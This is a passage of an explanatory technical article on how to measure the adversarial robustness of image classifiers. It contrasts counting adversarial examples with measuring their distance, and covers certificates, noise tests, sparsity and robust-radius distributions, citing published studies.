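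A version that kept going after the first adversarial example could count the choices of pixels that allow one. The share of such choices could differ greatly from the adversarial fraction. In the four-pixel classifier above, only one of the four ways to choose three pixels (pixels 1, 3 and 4) allows an adversarial example, which is 25% of the choices. But only about 0.09% of the possible values for those three pixels change the label.

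## Since 2018: whether the number of errors or their nearness matters

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether it is worth counting adversarial examples once a program has found one.

### One error is enough

An attacker doesn't pick changes at random. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes a dissent by one co-author, Ian Goodfellow, who holds that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. He argues that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether different networks share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which turns each image into one new image. A single image has no volume, yet most undefended networks mislabel it.

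The arithmetic supports his view. If a CIFAR-10 region holds 10³⁷⁸⁰ stored images and its adversarial fraction is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it still contains 10³⁶⁸⁰ adversarial examples. A program that draws a billion random images per second would need about 3 × 10⁸³ years, on average, to find one, while a gradient attack might find one in twenty steps. On this view, the only useful facts about an image are its robust radius and whether it has a certificate.

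### Some error nearly always exists

Baluta, Saxena and colleagues, who built the counting program NPAQ, start from the opposite view, that a network is more robust the fewer adversarial examples it has. The best argument for counting is that, for many networks, the yes/no question of whether any adversarial example exists around an input always has the same answer.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, tested CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, various kinds of data augmentation or several old defences. All of them had 0% accuracy under attack, so robust accuracy can't distinguish between them. Olivier and Raj also imagine a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial examples around every image. It would also score 0%, although it might help in practice, where attacks are harder to carry out than on research datasets.

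Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, go further and call efforts to certify robustness futile. Their definition of robustness requires the label to stay constant within ε of every possible input. No classifier with two labels can meet this requirement on a continuous range of inputs, because inputs next to the boundary between the labels always fail. One of their example classifiers takes a single number as input and switches labels at about 0.695, so the training point 0.7 is only about 0.005 from the other label. This is a good argument against demanding robustness everywhere, but it doesn't affect a certificate for one photograph.

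Most of Gilmer's co-authors also care about how common errors are, but their reason is that real attackers have more freedom than the usual rules allow. They looked for a real system in which an attacker must make an invisible change to a given image, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer composes an image from scratch. The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. They argue that a classifier should only be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the inputs open to the attacker.

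Adversarial training can make the test set attack easier. In Olivier and Raj's tests, it raised a standard network's error rate on unchanged images from 12% to 19%. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network by drawing a randomly placed line across each digit. Half of the time, they needed six tries or fewer to fool the network. This attack uses no gradients, so its success depends directly on how common errors are among digits with such lines.

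### When the two measures disagree

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, draw two classifiers that rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are judged by the number of errors or by their nearness. A numerical example shows how much the two measures can disagree. It considers all inputs within ℓ2 distance 1 of an original with 3,072 values, ignoring the limits on brightness.

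- Classifier A is right up to distance 0.9 and wrong beyond it in every direction.
- Classifier B is wrong only beyond a flat boundary that passes 0.1 from the original.

A's robust radius is nine times B's, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. The safe part of A's region makes up 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so almost every input in the region is adversarial. For B, the adversarial fraction is at most one in ten million. An attacker limited to distance 0.5 can fool B but not A. Random changes drawn from the whole region almost always fool A and almost never fool B.

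Baluta and colleagues use this kind of case to answer the objection that attackers exploit the weakest point. For randomized smoothing, a network with fewer errors under the noise is a better choice than one with more, even if its nearest error is closer.

### Stable under noise, open to attack

The figure for classifier B comes from a theorem in Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance d from an image with n values, and a program picks random inputs within distance r of the image. The probability that one of them lies beyond the boundary is at most

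½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

With d = 0.1, r = 1 and n = 3,072, the bound is about 10⁻⁷. It shrinks exponentially as n grows, so in a large image even long random changes will rarely cross a nearby boundary.

Sutton and colleagues then measured the effect on real networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a German traffic sign dataset into pairs of classes and trained a convolutional network on each pair. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each vulnerable image, meaning one with a known adversarial example, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the ℓ2 length of the adversarial change. The table gives percentages for test images, and the first three rows are medians over the pairs of classes. The last three columns show the share of vulnerable images that the network mislabelled after at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

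| Images | Accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5 | 97.1 | not tested | not tested | 1.4 |

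With noise up to twice the length of the attack, 2,000 random tries failed to cause an error on more than 99% of the vulnerable images. A tester who relied on random changes would conclude that these networks were stable.

The theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size. If each image faced a single flat boundary, 2,000 random changes using noise up to ten times as long would succeed on at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the measured figure is 40.6%. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction for each image and so missed nearer errors. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

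### What errors in noise imply about distance

Errors that are rare under noise are usually still close to the input, which makes their rarity less reassuring. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows why they are usually close.

Let μ be the probability, below ½, that a network mislabels a copy of an image with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. If the errors lie behind a flat boundary, the formula from randomized smoothing puts that boundary at distance

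−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the original. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.5 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. So the network gets 99% of these large random changes right, and yet a change 24 times shorter fools it.

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a result for errors of any shape. Take a set of errors with probability μ and widen it by a distance t in every direction. The widened set has the smallest probability when the errors lie behind a flat boundary, so for any network

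P(a noisy copy lies within t of an error) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

The right-hand side equals one half when t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

Suppose a network mislabels only one noisy copy in a million at σ = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) = −4.75, so at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.48 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.71. The noise has already moved the copies by 5.5, more than ten times the 0.48. For the median distance to reach 1, the error rate would have to fall below about 10⁻²³, which no one could confirm by sampling.

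The inequality applies to noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose the network is right everywhere within 5.88 of the original and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 lands beyond 5.88 about once in a million tries, so μ is again 10⁻⁶. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original and therefore 0.34 from the nearest error, which is within the bound of 0.48. The original is 5.88 from the nearest error, more than twelve times the bound.

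Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether original images are close to errors. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. From this they calculated how far away the nearest error would be if the boundary were flat, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. The two distances were close for most images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They differed most for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the errors PGD found were further away than predicted.

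The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to the pattern. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, but under noise with σ = 0.3 it labelled 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Training can therefore move the nearest error further away and still make errors more common. Earlier work suggests that the network learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which cancels small changes but does not help against large ones.

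Noise tests can also expose false defences with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that only hid the model's gradients, and none improved accuracy under noise.

### Measures in between

Several measures combine the frequency of errors with their distance from the input or with an attacker's search. The simplest is probabilistic robustness, which a network has if it classifies the input correctly under most, but not necessarily all, random changes in a region. Robey and colleagues trained networks for probabilistic robustness in 2022 and, according to Olivier and Raj, found it largely uncorrelated with robustness to attacks.

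Baluta and colleagues found a closer connection. Their program PROVERO samples random inputs to decide whether the adversarial fraction is below a threshold, and they used it to find the largest ε at which the fraction stays below about one in a thousand. Over 38 networks, this distance had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded, and 0.84 with the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. For one ImageNet network, the correlations were only 0.58 and 0.49. Because each correlation compares 25 images on the same network, the results show that images with common errors also tend to have near ones, but not that this distance would rank two networks correctly.

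Olivier and Raj measure how much of a region an attacker has to search. For an ℓ∞ region, they start with a random change that moves every value by exactly ε, up or down. PGD then alters m randomly chosen values of that change, and they find the smallest m at which the attack succeeds. The adversarial sparsity is the average of this m over many random starts, and a high sparsity means that adversarial examples are rare. An input with n values has 2ⁿ such starting changes. If k of them are adversarial and scattered at random, the sparsity is roughly n − log₂k, so each extra point of sparsity means about half as many adversarial examples.

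An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a sparsity of 57, and one trained against PGD had 277. Compressing the input with JPEG, an old defence, raised the ordinary network's sparsity to about 80. By the rough formula, which fails if adversarial examples cluster together, JPEG removes all but one in several million of them. This is close to the hypothetical defence that removes 99% of them, yet PGD still succeeded on every image. JPEG gave no such improvement under ℓ2 distance.

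Among strong defences, networks with higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks often had lower sparsity. This is partly because Olivier and Raj average sparsity only over images that the attack can still cause the network to misclassify. A network with higher accuracy under attack has fewer easy images in that average, so the hard ones make up more of it.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, average over images while keeping the worst case within each region. Their certificate may be wrong for some images, but it satisfies

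P(the attack changes the label and the certificate approves the image) ≤ α

for any permitted change, where the probability covers the choice of the original image, the noise and the images used to set up the method. In an ImageNet test at ℓ2 radius 0.14 with α = 5%, it approved 56% of the images, and randomized smoothing certified 70%. The approval step took one run of the network instead of 1,950, and choosing the label by vote took another 50.

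The 5% is a share of all images. If only 56% are approved, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong, though the measured error was 2.3%. The guarantee also assumes that original images come from the same source as the images used to set up the method. It may not hold for an attacker who can choose which image to start from, because the failures could all belong to one class.

Measuring the distribution of robust radii removes the need to choose ε in advance. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues ran a complete verifier repeatedly on each image to bracket its robust radius. For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve.

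Suppose two such networks both have a median radius of 0.02, but about two thirds of the radii lie within a factor of 1.2 of the median for the first network and within a factor of 2 for the second. Among correctly labelled images, both networks have a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.01, robust accuracy is over 99.9% for the first and 84% for the second. At ε = 0.04, it is almost zero for the first and 16% for the second.

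The log-normal curve did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, the verifier was too slow to give precise radii. Even where the curve fits, the sample could miss a few images with unusually small radii, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

### Choosing a measure

Against an attacker who can study the network, the nearness of errors matters more than their number, and the right evidence is a certificate covering the changes the attacker can make. A small adversarial fraction offers little protection, as the JPEG defence shows. The error rate on unchanged images also matters if the attacker can choose the starting image.

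How much accuracy on unchanged images to give up for robustness depends on how often attackers appear. Olivier and Raj tested a network that, after ordinary training, correctly labelled 88% of unchanged images and none under an ℓ∞ attack. After adversarial training, it correctly labelled 81% of unchanged images and 47% under attack. The adversarially trained network therefore makes fewer errors overall when the share q of inputs that come from an attacker is above about 13%, the point where 47q = 7(1 − q). Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar comparison in which the threshold was 7.1%.

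For random faults, such as sensor noise, frequency is the right measure. If a camera takes 30 pictures per second and independent noise causes an error in one picture per million, the system makes a mistake about every nine hours. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it would in practice never make one, however close the nearest adversarial example is. But the error rate must be estimated for the faults that will occur in use. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate under several kinds of noise but less accurate under a severe change of contrast, at 55% compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

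The distribution of robust radii is the most informative way to rank two networks, because it shows whether their order changes with ε. If a verifier can't finish, the distances found by the same strong attack on both networks are a weaker substitute, since the attack may work better on one of them. Counts and sparsity are most useful when every image has an adversarial example within the chosen ε on both networks, because robust accuracy is then zero for both.
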